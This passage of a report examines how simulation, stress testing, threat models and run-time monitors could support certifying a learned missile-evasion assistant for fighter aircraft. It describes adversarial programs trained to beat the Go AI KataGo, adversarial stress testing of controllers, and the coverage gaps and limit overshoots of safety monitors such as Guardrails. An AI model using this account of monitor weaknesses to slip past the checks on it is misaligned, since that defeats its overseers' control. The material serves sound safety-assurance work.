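3. It makes small random changes to the engagements in that tenth, such as a slightly later warning or a stronger gust. It keeps a changed engagement only if it still bottoms out below 600 metres, and uses an acceptance rule that preserves the original probabilities.
4. When it has a full new batch, it finds the lowest tenth again, perhaps those below 450 metres, and repeats the process until the threshold reaches the floor.

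The failure probability is the product of the probabilities at each level:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₇ | F₆)

Seven levels, each with a one in ten chance of being reached from the one before, give a probability of 10⁻⁷. With N runs per level, the relative variance at each level is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N), or 9/N, which adds up to 63/N over seven levels. A 10 per cent error means a relative variance of 0.01, so each level needs about 6,300 runs and all seven need about 44,000, compared with a billion for plain simulation.

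This calculation assumes the runs are independent, but engagements that descend from the same parent resemble each other. If that resemblance tripled the variance, the team would need about 132,000 runs, which would still take very little computing. Using small batches is a greater risk because it can make the estimate badly wrong.

Subset simulation also needs near misses to guide its stages towards a failure. An agent that turns too slowly will produce many near misses before a breach, but a frozen height reading may produce none, because the engagement looks safe until the aircraft flies into the ground. Subset simulation may miss such a fault altogether, so the team has to inject faults of that kind deliberately.

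### Searching for likely failures

In adaptive stress testing, a second learning program tries to make the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let this search program choose the disturbances that a random simulation would leave to chance, such as gusts or another aircraft's turns. Its reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure;
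- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not;
- at every earlier step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program scores highest when it finds a failure whose whole chain of disturbances is relatively likely. If the score ignored likelihood, the program could nearly always cause a collision by making another aircraft swerve at the final moment, and engineers would learn very little from it.

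The search program can work without access to the system's internals. It chooses the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, returns to promising sequences and tries new continuations. This method would suit an assistant that a contractor supplies as sealed software.

Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and rewarded the search for making one fail while the other survived. A developer who has retrained a combat agent could use this method to look for engagements that the old version survives and the new one does not. The search produces a set of failures with some indication of how likely each one is, but not a failure rate. If it finds nothing, there may be no failure that it could reach, or it may have missed one.

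### ACAS X and its encounter models

The closest certified precedent is ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, both systems advise the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. They therefore resemble a missile-evasion assistant's advisory mode more than its flying mode.

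ACAS X takes its advice from a table that developers computed by dynamic programming. The calculation starts at the moment of collision and works backwards, finding the expected penalty for each possible advisory in each situation, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for an alert. As in reinforcement learning, the result depends on a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, so the developers needed a good one.

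Katz and colleagues, who include developers of ACAS X, describe encounter models based on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. Researchers picked out the close encounters and fitted two linked statistical models, one for how an encounter begins and another for how the aircraft's movements change from moment to moment. They could then generate as many new encounters as they wanted, with realistic combinations of height, speed and turn.

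Lee and colleagues reproduce American regulatory results for ACAS Xa, the airliner version. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

| Encounter set | Simulated encounters | Near collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000, ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 |
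| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

Europe built its own model from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, used encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The world's jet airliners now fly 75 million hours a year and would need 400 years to fly that much. The simulations were feasible because each encounter covered only about 70 seconds around the closest approach, which applies Butler and Finelli's exception on a large scale.

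The developers also compared what happened with and without the system. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that an early version cut near collisions to 1.48 per cent of the number without it. The system caused more than half of the remaining near collisions by advising a manoeuvre in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. An applicant could sort missile hits in the same way, by whether the aircraft would have been hit without the assistant. This would help to settle whether a hit counts as the assistant endangering the aircraft or failing to save it.

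### What the stress tests of ACAS X found

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near collisions in 18. That figure is not a failure rate, because the encounters began from positions likely to lead to trouble and the search program then chose the disturbances. In a separate comparison with equal computing time on a laptop, plain random simulation found no near collisions.

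Several failures depended on timing. In one, the aircraft swapped heights during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so the advice to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other. Other failures occurred only when a pilot at first manoeuvred against the advice, or when an aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues considered such behaviour extremely rare in operation.

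Searches of 100 three-aircraft encounters produced 25 near collisions. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and were instructed to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it.

The side-by-side tests covered 2,700 starting positions in each direction. ACAS X failed where TCAS did not in 28 encounters, and TCAS failed where ACAS X did not in 39. ACAS X tends to alert later, which spares pilots many unnecessary warnings but occasionally leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The overall averages did not show this, and designers needed to know it to decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

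### How far regulators relied on simulation

The safety figures that designers presented to the standards committees came from simulation. In two flight-test campaigns during development, crews flew 279 scripted encounters, which the team used to check and correct its simulation tools, gather pilots' opinions and find performance problems. Katz and colleagues state that such flights are not meant to show that a system meets its safety requirements. A later nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations showed that the traffic alerts and tracking software still needed changes, despite the millions of simulated encounters.

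RTCA, the American standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Manufacturers must still show that their equipment meets the standard and get airworthiness approval for each installation. In Europe, EUROCONTROL prepared its study for EASA and recommended accepting the system. EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023) proposed introducing it, and a later EASA opinion covered the rules that would permit its use. FlightGlobal reports that installation will not be compulsory.

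For the collision rate, this is close to full credit on the scale used for helicopters, because flight data support the simulator instead of proving the rate directly. But the regulators had other reasons for confidence. ACAS X had to perform at least as well as TCAS, which had been in service for decades, and a simulator error that affects both systems equally matters less in such a comparison. ACAS X is also a last layer of protection behind air traffic control. Both systems broadcast every manoeuvre they advise, so researchers can study how they perform, and EUROCONTROL asked for monitoring in service to catch risks missing from its simulated encounters. The missile-evasion assistant has no certified predecessor to be compared with, and its users may discover its weaknesses during a war.

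### Combat has no recorded profile

The sampling methods carry over to combat fairly easily, but the encounter models do not. Radar has recorded millions of hours of airline traffic, but no air force has a comparable record of modern missile engagements. Records from past wars describe older missiles, different aircraft and an enemy who may have changed tactics since.

Even the civil results depend heavily on which encounters the team simulates. The same version of ACAS Xa had more than 100 times as many near collisions per encounter in SA01 as in LLCEM, and its advantage over TCAS ranged from 17 to 54 per cent across the three encounter sets. These figures do not contradict each other, because the sets were not competing forecasts of the same traffic. But the differences show that a failure rate means little without a description of the encounters used to calculate it.

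For combat, an applicant can calculate

P(fail) = P(S₁) P(fail | S₁) + P(S₂) P(fail | S₂) + …

where each S is a class of engagement. Suppose the assistant fails once in a million engagements against a single missile, but once in 1,000 against two missiles at low level. If pairs of missiles make up 1 per cent of engagements, the overall rate is about 11 in a million. If the enemy learns to fire in pairs and they make up 20 per cent, it rises to about 200 in a million, although the software has not changed. More simulation would make both conditional rates more precise without helping anyone to choose between 1 and 20 per cent.

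Ashmore suggests estimating the mix from discussions with users, development work and service data, and testing against several mixes if necessary. This is reasonable for combat if the applicant reports the rate for each class as well as the totals. An authority could set a limit for each class, or assume the least favourable mix, which in the example gives one failure in 1,000. It could also clear the assistant only against single missiles. It should not accept a single very small number whose assumed mix appears only in an annex.

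Adaptive stress testing needs a similar adjustment. Engineers can measure the probabilities of gusts, sensor errors and pilot delays, but an enemy chooses when to fire and will repeat whatever works. The search program should therefore look for the enemy's most damaging option within the missile's physical limits, without penalizing unusual enemy choices. The authority and the crews would learn which attacks to worry about, but not how often to expect them.

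### Recent work on learned controllers

Because the overall mix is so uncertain, certifying the conditions in which an assistant works may be more useful. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with adaptive exploration to map where a system fails and to certify failure probabilities for sets of starting states. For the missile-evasion assistant, the set might include every starting state above 5,000 feet and 220 metres a second with one missile at least ten seconds away. The aircraft could offer the flying mode only inside that set. The applicant would still need to justify how it distributed the starting states within the set, but would no longer have to predict how often crews would enter it.

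A learned agent may fail in unrelated ways, so its failures may occur in several separate regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling to handle such cases. This addresses the weakness in the height-sensor example, but an applicant would still have to show that the method works on their agent. Katz and colleagues record that stress testing has spread from ACAS X to flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models.

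They are more cautious about replacing the ACAS X table with a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, which they say is often brittle and needs careful tuning. ACAS X is therefore a weaker precedent for approving a learned combat agent than for using simulation to test one. Researchers have, however, compressed ACAS X tables into neural networks and used formal verification to check simple properties over a whole range of inputs. For example, they could check whether the network always advises a climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other is below. A similar proof might establish that a combat agent never commands a descent when its height reading is below a set value. The proof would cover every reading in that range, including those no sampling method had tried, but it would not cover a frozen sensor that reports the wrong height.

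## What are synthetic threats and simulated opponents worth as evidence?

With enough computing power, a team can measure very precisely how often the missile-evasion assistant loses to a simulated missile. That figure applies to a real missile only to the extent that the threat model resembles it. Flight tests do little to check the resemblance, because the missile in a flight test is usually the same simulated one. Tests against simulated enemy pilots are further limited because a real enemy can study the assistant and look for tactics its developers never tried.

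### Where a threat model comes from

The most reliable way to model a missile is to start with a real one. An air force may capture one, or get one from an ally that operates the type, then weigh it, fire its motor on a test stand and point its seeker (the sensor that finds the target) at flares. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes the American office that helps to obtain such equipment, which DOT&E runs jointly with the Defense Intelligence Agency. Testers use the weapons directly, and engineers take them apart to design physical or digital surrogates. For fiscal 2026 the office listed 50 priorities for acquiring foreign weapons.

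Analysts who don't have the missile have to estimate its characteristics. Photographs show its size and shape, radar and satellites may track test firings, and wreckage from a foreign war may reveal a component. Where even that evidence is missing, engineers assume what a competent designer would have done with the technology of the time. One model usually mixes measurements, intelligence estimates and guesses. The missile's diameter may be measured, for instance, while its range is estimated and its response to a flare is guessed.

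A threat model can be misleading if it omits a single feature. Some shoulder-launched missiles sense ultraviolet as well as infrared light. *Modelling Ultraviolet Threats* (James, 2016) set out to model the seekers of two of them, the Chinese FN-16 and the Russian Verba. A flare that looks like an engine in infrared may not look like one in ultraviolet, so an agent trained against an infrared-only model could learn to rely on flares that the real seeker would ignore.

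Demand for threat models is large. In fiscal 2025 the American office completed 20 radar, infrared and optical threat models, along with more than 50 detailed emulations that respond to jamming. Its database lists about 3,380 threats but only a little over 2,000 surrogates, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment to represent them. Unless some of these represent several threats each, hundreds of threats are not represented.

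### What validation means without the real weapon

Guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, makes the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency the final validation authority for threat weapons in programmes the office oversees. Validators are supposed to assess how much a surrogate differs from the weapon crews would meet in combat. If nobody has the weapon, they can compare the model only with the agreed intelligence estimate, so a validated missile model may accurately reproduce an estimate that is wrong.

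The US Navy's *Validation of Navy Threat Simulators, Targets and Digital Threat Models and Simulations* (2017) has the clearest disclosure rule. The validation report must list the differences between the model and the current approved intelligence, and explain how they could affect a test. Someone independent of the developer leads the validation, and new intelligence may require a fresh one. Threat simulators built for training have historically needed no validation, but they must be validated before they are used in a test. The instruction was due to expire after five years unless renewed, so it may no longer be in force.

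DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) allows simulated threats where real ones are unavailable, but forbids developers to validate a model with the data they used to create, fit or train it. Where live data are missing, developers may check the model's parts separately, ask experts to review it or compare it with a more detailed model. The manual warns that the lack of live data may still prevent accreditation.

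Reports must state the model's assumptions, limitations and uncertainty, and the live data used to validate it. DoD separates statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more samples, from systematic uncertainty, which does not, and requires numerical estimates of both, even rough ones. Random variation in a rocket motor's thrust is statistical. If analysts assume that the missile can pull 30 g when it can really pull 40, the error is systematic because it is the same in every simulated engagement.

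The US Space Force's *Threat Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis Guidance* (2025), which covers threats to satellites, requires analysts to build models only from validated intelligence, so that teams don't each invent their own threat. Analysts may depart from the intelligence in "excursions" if they label them and explain how and why they differ, but they may not do so in simulations that fall under the Pentagon's formal testing rules. The same tension between keeping threat models consistent and exploring alternatives affects combat aircraft. For a combat assistant, excursions are some of the most useful runs because they show how much a result depends on the intelligence estimate. The applicant should label them in the same way.

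Britain doesn't appear to have a public rule for threat models. RA 5812, its general rule on simulation, requires the pedigree of the data, the uncertainty and a sensitivity analysis, for a model of a missile as much as for a model of an airframe. British testers also collect live data. Janes reports a trial in Sweden in which a missile-warning system and a jamming laser defeated every shoulder-launched missile threat presented to them. Testers can use such trials to check how a seeker model responds to jamming if they record the seeker's behaviour as well as the result.

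### How well each part of a threat can be checked

The rows below are ordered by judgement, from the easiest part to check to the hardest, assuming engineers have a seeker to examine.

| Part of the threat | What engineers can observe | What often stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's motion | Size, shape, tracks of test firings | Guidance software |
| Missile's seeker | Response to flares and lasers on a bench | Behaviour in scenes nobody has tried |
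| Radar's modes | Signals recorded in peacetime | Modes kept back for war |
| Jammer's behaviour | Signals it sends when something provokes it | Response to signals it has not met before |

A missile's motion comes first because physics limits the possible errors. After the motor burns out in level flight, drag slows the missile roughly according to

V = V₀ / (1 + kV₀t)

where V₀ is its speed at burnout, t is the time since then and k depends on air density, drag, frontal area and mass. With V₀ at 1,000 metres a second and k at 0.00003 per metre, the missile is flying at about 769 metres a second after ten seconds. If analysts have underestimated k by 10 per cent, the true speed is about 752, an error of only 2 per cent.

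The guidance software can make a much larger difference. Sun and Tan simulated one missile shot from 30 kilometres with two steering methods, changing nothing else. The missile took 36 seconds to hit and arrived at Mach 1.35 when it used a simple method that steers according to how fast the direction to the target is changing. It took 28 seconds and arrived at Mach 1.71 when it first climbed into thinner air. An assistant that timed its turn for the slower missile could therefore turn eight seconds too late. This is only an illustration, because it is a single case and its original trajectory data no longer exist.

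Without a captured seeker, the second and third rows would swap. A radar has to transmit, so other countries can record it, whereas a passive seeker emits nothing to record. A jammer is hardest to model because its output depends on what it receives. Aircraft would have to provoke it with their own radars to learn how it reacts, and its owner can change the reaction with new software. The American threat office is developing models of jammers that use AI, but nobody can check such a model against signals an enemy has never transmitted.

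### Synthetic sensor data

The assistant does not observe the missile directly. It receives warnings and tracks from sensors, which the simulation also has to imitate. To create an infrared scene, a program calculates how much radiation comes from the aircraft's skin and exhaust, how much the air absorbs, and how the optics and detector degrade the image. The strength of the signal at the missile's seeker is about

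E = Iτ / R²

where I is the aircraft's infrared intensity in that direction, τ is the share that passes through the air and R is the distance. If the seeker needs a fixed minimum signal, its lock-on range varies with the square root of I. A simulated exhaust that is 20 per cent too dim cuts an 8-kilometre range to about 7.2 kilometres (treating τ as constant), and the aircraft looks safe at distances where a real missile would already be tracking it.

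Errors of this kind can also come from a model of one's own aircraft. According to DSIAC's *Aircraft Engine Exhaust Plume Phenomenology Modeling Improvements for Better HITL Scene Generation*, developers simplified the original F-16C exhaust model partly because computers were too slow for a fuller calculation. An F-16's owner can at least measure its exhaust and correct the model.

Radar is less sensitive to such errors, because its detection range varies with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section. Doubling the cross-section adds only 19 per cent to the range. A sensor's mistakes are harder to imitate. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) lists false alarms from warning receivers, ambiguous radar measurements of range and speed, and infrared tracks that disappear when a target has too little contrast with the sky. If a simulation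 gives the missile-evasion agent the missile's position directly, the agent gets no practice in deciding whether a warning is real. A false warning could make the assistant recommend a violent turn that wastes speed and height.

EASA's concept paper on machine learning calls for applicants to trace data back to their origin, and the data requirements of Agogino and colleagues include representativeness, meaning that the data represent the conditions of use. For synthetic data, the applicant should trace the origin past the program that drew the image, through the seeker or exhaust model, to the measurement or estimate behind that model. Ten million images generated from one guess about the enemy contain no more information about the enemy than the guess itself, and nobody can confirm that they are representative without some real data to compare them with.

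For most of the X-62A's history, its agents had no such problem because they received the opponent's data directly. Search puts the description of an opponent at fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could send megabits every second. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* notes that the two aircraft exchanged data throughout even the dogfights with a crewed F-16. The 2026 intercepts replaced that data with a live infrared feed, which tests how the agent handles real sensor data but not how it responds to an enemy weapon. Engineers could also use the recordings for validation, by recreating each intercept in simulation and comparing how often the real and synthetic tracks drop out or jump to the wrong object.

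### From scripted opponents to self-play

Simulating an enemy pilot requires a model of the pilot's behaviour as well as the aircraft. A scripted opponent follows a fixed plan, a rule-based one chooses among programmed responses, and a self-play agent learns by fighting earlier versions of itself. DeMay and colleagues report that the opponents the Johns Hopkins laboratory supplied for the AlphaDogfight Trials covered this range.

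| Opponent | Behaviour | What it was meant to resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie | Flies straight and level at a fixed speed | Cruise missile |
| Rosie | Makes small changes of height and speed at set times | Simple turning fight |
| BUD FSM | Recognises the state of the fight and picks a programmed response | Novice pilot |
| AlphaMav0 | Uses a policy learned through self-play | Expert pilot |

The last column shows what the designers meant each opponent to resemble, not measurements of how closely it does. The simpler opponents are still useful for testing. An agent that cannot catch Zombie has a basic fault, and engineers can repeat the same fight exactly after fixing it. A rule-based opponent can test whether the agent copes with a known trick, such as slowing sharply so that a pursuer flies past.

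The laboratory trained its self-play agents against a collection of frozen earlier versions. The newest agent fought the stronger versions more often, and when it won often enough, the system added a copy of it to the collection. This gives a learner opponents of suitable skill that nobody has to program. However, every opponent descends from the same starting point, and later versions get no practice against a tactic that no earlier version tried.

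The laboratory rated its agents with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A single score per agent cannot show that agents beat each other in a circle. If agent A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A by the same margin, all three get equal ratings, even though each usually loses to one of the others. An authority that saw only the ratings could miss this weakness, and an enemy who discovered it would use the winning tactic every time.

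### What a win rate covers

An agent's win rate against a pool of opponents is a weighted average, like the failure rate over a mix of engagements. It doesn't measure how the agent would do against opponents outside the pool, where its win rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If the agent wins 98 per cent of fights against the pool but 30 per cent of the enemy's pilots use tactics from outside it, the guaranteed overall win rate is only 0.7 × 98, or about 69 per cent, and it falls to zero if all of them use such tactics.

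Even if the applicant could show that future opponents and those in the pool were random draws from the same population, the sample size would be the number of opponents in the pool, not the number of fights. If an agent reliably beat all 102 members of a league like the one that trained Heron's Falco, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of similar opponents it could not reliably beat would be about 2.9 per cent, however many billions of fights it had. League members are not independent draws, however, because they learn from one another, and an enemy who has seen the agent fly is not a random draw.

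In the AlphaDogfight results, one agent's perfect record against a human expert did not show how it would do against an opponent that fought differently. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* reports that Lockheed Martin's agent beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. Falco beat Banger by the same score, but Lockheed's agent lost heavily to Falco.

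### How attackers beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides stronger evidence, because its rules are exact and researchers can play as many games as they like. KataGo, a program that learned largely through self-play, is far stronger than any human. In 2022 researchers led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting.

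The attack program won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo failed to recognise the danger until it was too late to save the stones. People could learn the method too. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program without a computer's help during play. The attack program won far fewer games against Go programs it had not trained against, though human players could adapt the method to them.

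KataGo's developers then added examples of the attack to its training. Members of the same research group tested that defence and two others, one that trained the program against a succession of new attackers and one that used a different type of neural network. They reported in 2024 that the defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won roughly 80 to 90 per cent of games. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring. No published defence appears to have withstood a new attacker since, although the weakness has become harder to exploit.

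Air combat differs from Go in ways that could help or hurt the defender. An enemy cannot practise millions of times against a combat agent without a copy of it, and an aircraft's physical limits rule out many strange tactics. But unlike KataGo, a combat agent has noisy sensors and incomplete information. An enemy who learned that the missile-evasion assistant always dives to the left might time a second missile for the bottom of that dive. In the advisory mode, pilots may make this harder by varying how they follow the advice, but that variation also makes the simulated survival rate less applicable.

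An applicant can test its agent with the Go researchers' method. A separate team would freeze the agent, train attackers against it, and report how much computing the training took and how often the best attacker won. As with adaptive stress testing, finding no successful attack would not prove that none exists.

### Large numbers or one's own assumptions

Supporters of this evidence argue that simulation is the only place, short of war, where a fighter can meet modern threats in realistic numbers. The Pentagon's test office relied on this argument for the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment, and it is hard to dispute. Refusing to use simulated threats would mean approving an assistant that nobody had tested in the situations it was built for.

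A simulated threat certifies the assistant only against the assumptions built into the threat model. The analysts who write the missile model and the developers who train the agent usually rely on the same intelligence, so an error in that intelligence will affect both the training and the test. Testing against real weapons does not completely avoid this problem, because a captured missile may be an older or export version.

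The second view is correct about claims that the assistant will defeat a particular missile, but it applies less to claims such as the height floor, which depend mainly on the aircraft. Simulated threats are also good evidence for comparisons that hold under every plausible model of the threat. If a new version of the agent survives more often than the old one against twelve models of the missile, an authority can have some confidence in the improvement without knowing which missile model is right.

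### Two seekers that fit the same intelligence

Much can depend on the choice of model. Suppose analysts have watched ten firings of an enemy missile at drones that released flares while flying straight, and the missile ignored the flares in seven. Two models of its seeker fit this record.

- Seeker A rejects any object that leaves the target's expected path. A flare quickly falls behind an aircraft flying straight, so the seeker ignores 70 per cent of flares. In a hard turn, the aircraft leaves the expected path too, and the seeker ignores only 20 per cent.
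- Seeker B compares the object's brightness at two wavelengths. It ignores 70 per cent of flares whether or not the aircraft turns.

The agent can choose a hard turn with flares or a dive behind a ridge. Suppose the aircraft survives the turn 95 per cent of the time if the missile follows a flare and 40 per cent if it does not. Its chance of survival is then 84 per cent against Seeker A (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40) but 56.5 per cent against Seeker B (0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40).

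| Manoeuvre | Survival against Seeker A | Survival against Seeker B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard turn with flares | 84% | 56.5% |
| Dive behind a ridge | 70% | 68% |

An agent trained against Seeker A will learn to turn, and one trained against Seeker B will learn to dive. With 100,000 simulated engagements for each figure, the random error would be no more than about 0.3 percentage points. The two seeker models differ by 27.5 points on the turn, roughly 90 times the random error, and more runs cannot reduce that difference.

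If p is the probability that Seeker A is the right model, the turn gives a survival rate of 56.5 + 27.5p per cent and the dive gives 68 + 2p. The turn is better only if p is above about 45 per cent. The ten firings cannot help estimate p, because both models predict the same result for straight flight. The applicant should report both columns, because reporting only the 84 per cent would hide a choice between seekers that the evidence does not settle. A cautious authority might prefer the dive, which gives at least 68 per cent against either model, though survival could be lower against a third seeker that also fits the record.

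The example also shows which new intelligence would be most useful. The missile would be 3.5 times as likely to ignore a flare from a turning drone under Seeker B as under Seeker A. Three such results in a row, if independent, would favour Seeker B by a factor of about 43. Those three observations would help more in choosing between the two manoeuvres than any number of further simulated engagements.

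## How much less must simulation prove when a separate monitor limits the assistant?

Some errors, such as a dive through the height floor, are dangerous whichever seeker the enemy's missile carries. Developers can guard against them without understanding the agent or the enemy by placing a run-time monitor between the agent and the flight controls, an arrangement called run-time assurance. The applicant then proves the monitor instead of the agent. The monitor is a smaller program that does not learn and does not change when developers retrain the agent.

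### How a monitor stops a dive

Suppose the missile-evasion agent is flying at 250 metres a second and has pushed the aircraft into a 30-degree dive. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a command, such as a roll rate or a load factor.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's height, speed and attitude, after checking the sensors against each other.
3. It calculates how low the aircraft would go if the command went through and a recovery began immediately afterwards.
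4. If that lowest point clears the floor with some margin, the command goes through to the controls.
5. If it does not, a switch disconnects the agent and connects the fallback, a simple program that rolls the wings level and pulls up.
6. When the aircraft is clear of the floor, the monitor can reconnect the agent.

The prediction in step 3 can be quite simple. An aircraft pulling up from a dive at angle γ loses a height of about

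V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

where V is its speed and n is the load factor in the pull-up. In this dive, a 5 g pull-up loses about 213 metres, and a second spent rolling level first costs another 125. The monitor therefore has to act about 340 metres above the floor. If a heavy load limits the aircraft to 4 g, it has to act at about 410 metres, and a monitor that still assumed 5 g would let the aircraft sink some 70 metres through the floor.

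### Moving the proof to the monitor

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes this arrangement in general terms. ASTM, an American standards body, first published the standard in 2017 and lists the 2021 issue, F3269-21, as active. The standard separates the limit that must hold (here the floor) from the threshold at which the monitor acts (here 340 metres above the floor, plus a margin). Crossing the threshold starts the recovery, but crossing the limit counts as a failure of the whole system, even if the fallback has already taken over.

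The designer must also work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can recover from it. ASTM requires designers to keep the system within those conditions. If the monitor can recognise a bad dive from any attitude but the fallback works only when the aircraft is upright, inverted flight is outside the coverage. The designer then has to add another fallback or stop the agent from rolling that far.

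*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to draft the standard's 2021 issue, explains how a separate monitor earns certification credit. The applicant assesses how serious a failure of the agent's function would be, then develops the monitor, switch and fallback with matching rigour. If a wrong command could destroy the aircraft, the monitor needs the highest level of assurance. The aircraft must meet the same requirement as before, but the proof now concerns a short program that engineers can review line by line. The avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), accepts that a learned component "may still contain surprises" and recommends verifying the surrounding architecture, ideally by mathematical proof.

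Under the British matrix, a monitor could change which simulations need the most assurance. If the monitor reduced the consequence of an agent's error from catastrophic to minor, simulation used as the controlling evidence about the agent would drop from Level A to Level B. Simulation used as the controlling evidence for the pull-up would be at Level A, but would only have to represent the aircraft, its sensors and the terrain, which the owner can measure.

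ASTM wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft and says only that it may suit parts of crewed-aircraft certification, so an applicant would need the authority's agreement to use it for a fighter. ASTM also advises designers against using a monitor to make up for a badly designed agent. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that an applicant can claim partial credit for good work on the agent.

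### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A has long used a separate safety monitor. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's safety trips, which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits and did not change when the Air Force upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to run machine-learning software. Calspan, a flight-research company, calls the aircraft's unmodified safety systems the "ultimate risk mitigator" for AI tests.

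In the December 2022 flights, engineers switched from one programme's agent to another's in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The safety trips also let retrained agents fly again within hours. Changing an agent restarts its count of failure-free hours, but not the count for the trips. Applicants could cite the trips' record of more than two decades if the Air Force released it, including how often the trips acted and whether they ever acted too late.

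A single-seat fighter has no safety pilot to take over when the monitor disconnects the assistant, so a combat assistant also needs an automatic recovery.

### Guardrails

In September 2024 the X-62A carried a different kind of monitor, Guardrails, which blends a safe command into the pilot's instead of switching abruptly between the two. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, by the monitor's developers, gives the fullest public account of a monitor tested on a fighter.

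Guardrails relies on a control barrier function. This is a number h, calculated from the aircraft's state, that is positive while the aircraft is safe and falls to zero at the edge of safety. The controller has to keep it from going negative. Height above the floor would be a poor choice for h, because an aircraft 50 metres up in a steep dive may already be beyond saving. Guardrails instead keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, and bases h on the smallest safety margin along that path. In the flight tests the backup was a level turn through 180 degrees. The command sent to the aircraft is

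u = (1 − e^(−βh)) u_pilot + e^(−βh) u_backup

where u_pilot is what the pilot or agent asks for, u_backup is what the backup manoeuvre requires, and β sets how gradually one gives way to the other. If β were 0.01 per metre, the backup would have 5 per cent of the control at a margin of 300 metres, 37 per cent at 100 metres and all of it at zero. An agent asking for 0 g against a backup asking for 2 g would get 0.1 g, 0.74 g and 2 g at those three points.

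The developers and the Air Force Test Pilot School flew 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September. A human pilot gave the commands in all of them and deliberately tried to break the limits. The tests fell into five kinds:

| Limits enforced | What the pilot did |
|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick to demand far more than 4 g |
| Height between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to descend through the floor |
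| Geofence (a boundary on the map) | Flew straight at it, then kept rolling towards it for about 25 seconds |
| Geofence and floor | Descended towards both so as to reach them at about the same time |
| Geofence, height and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes |

The developers report success on all 14 points. In the published flight data, the aircraft stayed inside the height limits and the geofence, and Guardrails returned control whenever the pilot turned away from a limit. However, the measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. Under ASTM's definition, these overshoots would be failures if 4 g was the limit that had to hold. The developers suggest adding a margin or using a better model of the controls.

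Guardrails also started to act well before the aircraft reached the floor, and the aircraft bobbed gently while the pilot pushed against it. In some tests the aircraft lost speed quickly, which Guardrails was not designed to prevent. The published account discloses these faults, but the lead developer runs a company that commercialises this kind of software, so an authority would want the full flight records.

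Fourteen successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent per test point, even if the points were independent. The developers provide stronger evidence by proving that h cannot go negative whatever the pilot or agent commands, provided that the commands do not jump abruptly with small changes in the aircraft's state. This is very useful for certification because the proof does not depend on how the agent was trained.

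The proof models the aircraft as a point mass in still air with an angle of attack of zero. An applicant must therefore still show that the real aircraft behaves closely enough like this model, even when an agent reverses its commands many times a second. The coverage is also too narrow for missile evasion. The backup turn assumes that the aircraft is upright, but the agents in Have Remy often rolled upside down and pulled, and a 4 g limit would forbid many of the turns that defeat a missile.

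### Have Holidays

The Guardrails flights tested a monitor without an AI agent. The Have Holidays campaign of April 2026 had both an outside supplier's agent and new safety rules. Kohler lists them separately, but DefenseScoop reports that the team installed the agent to evaluate the rules. If DefenseScoop is right, the campaign was close to the test an applicant needs, because a monitor has to restrain an agent that the monitor's designers do not fully understand.

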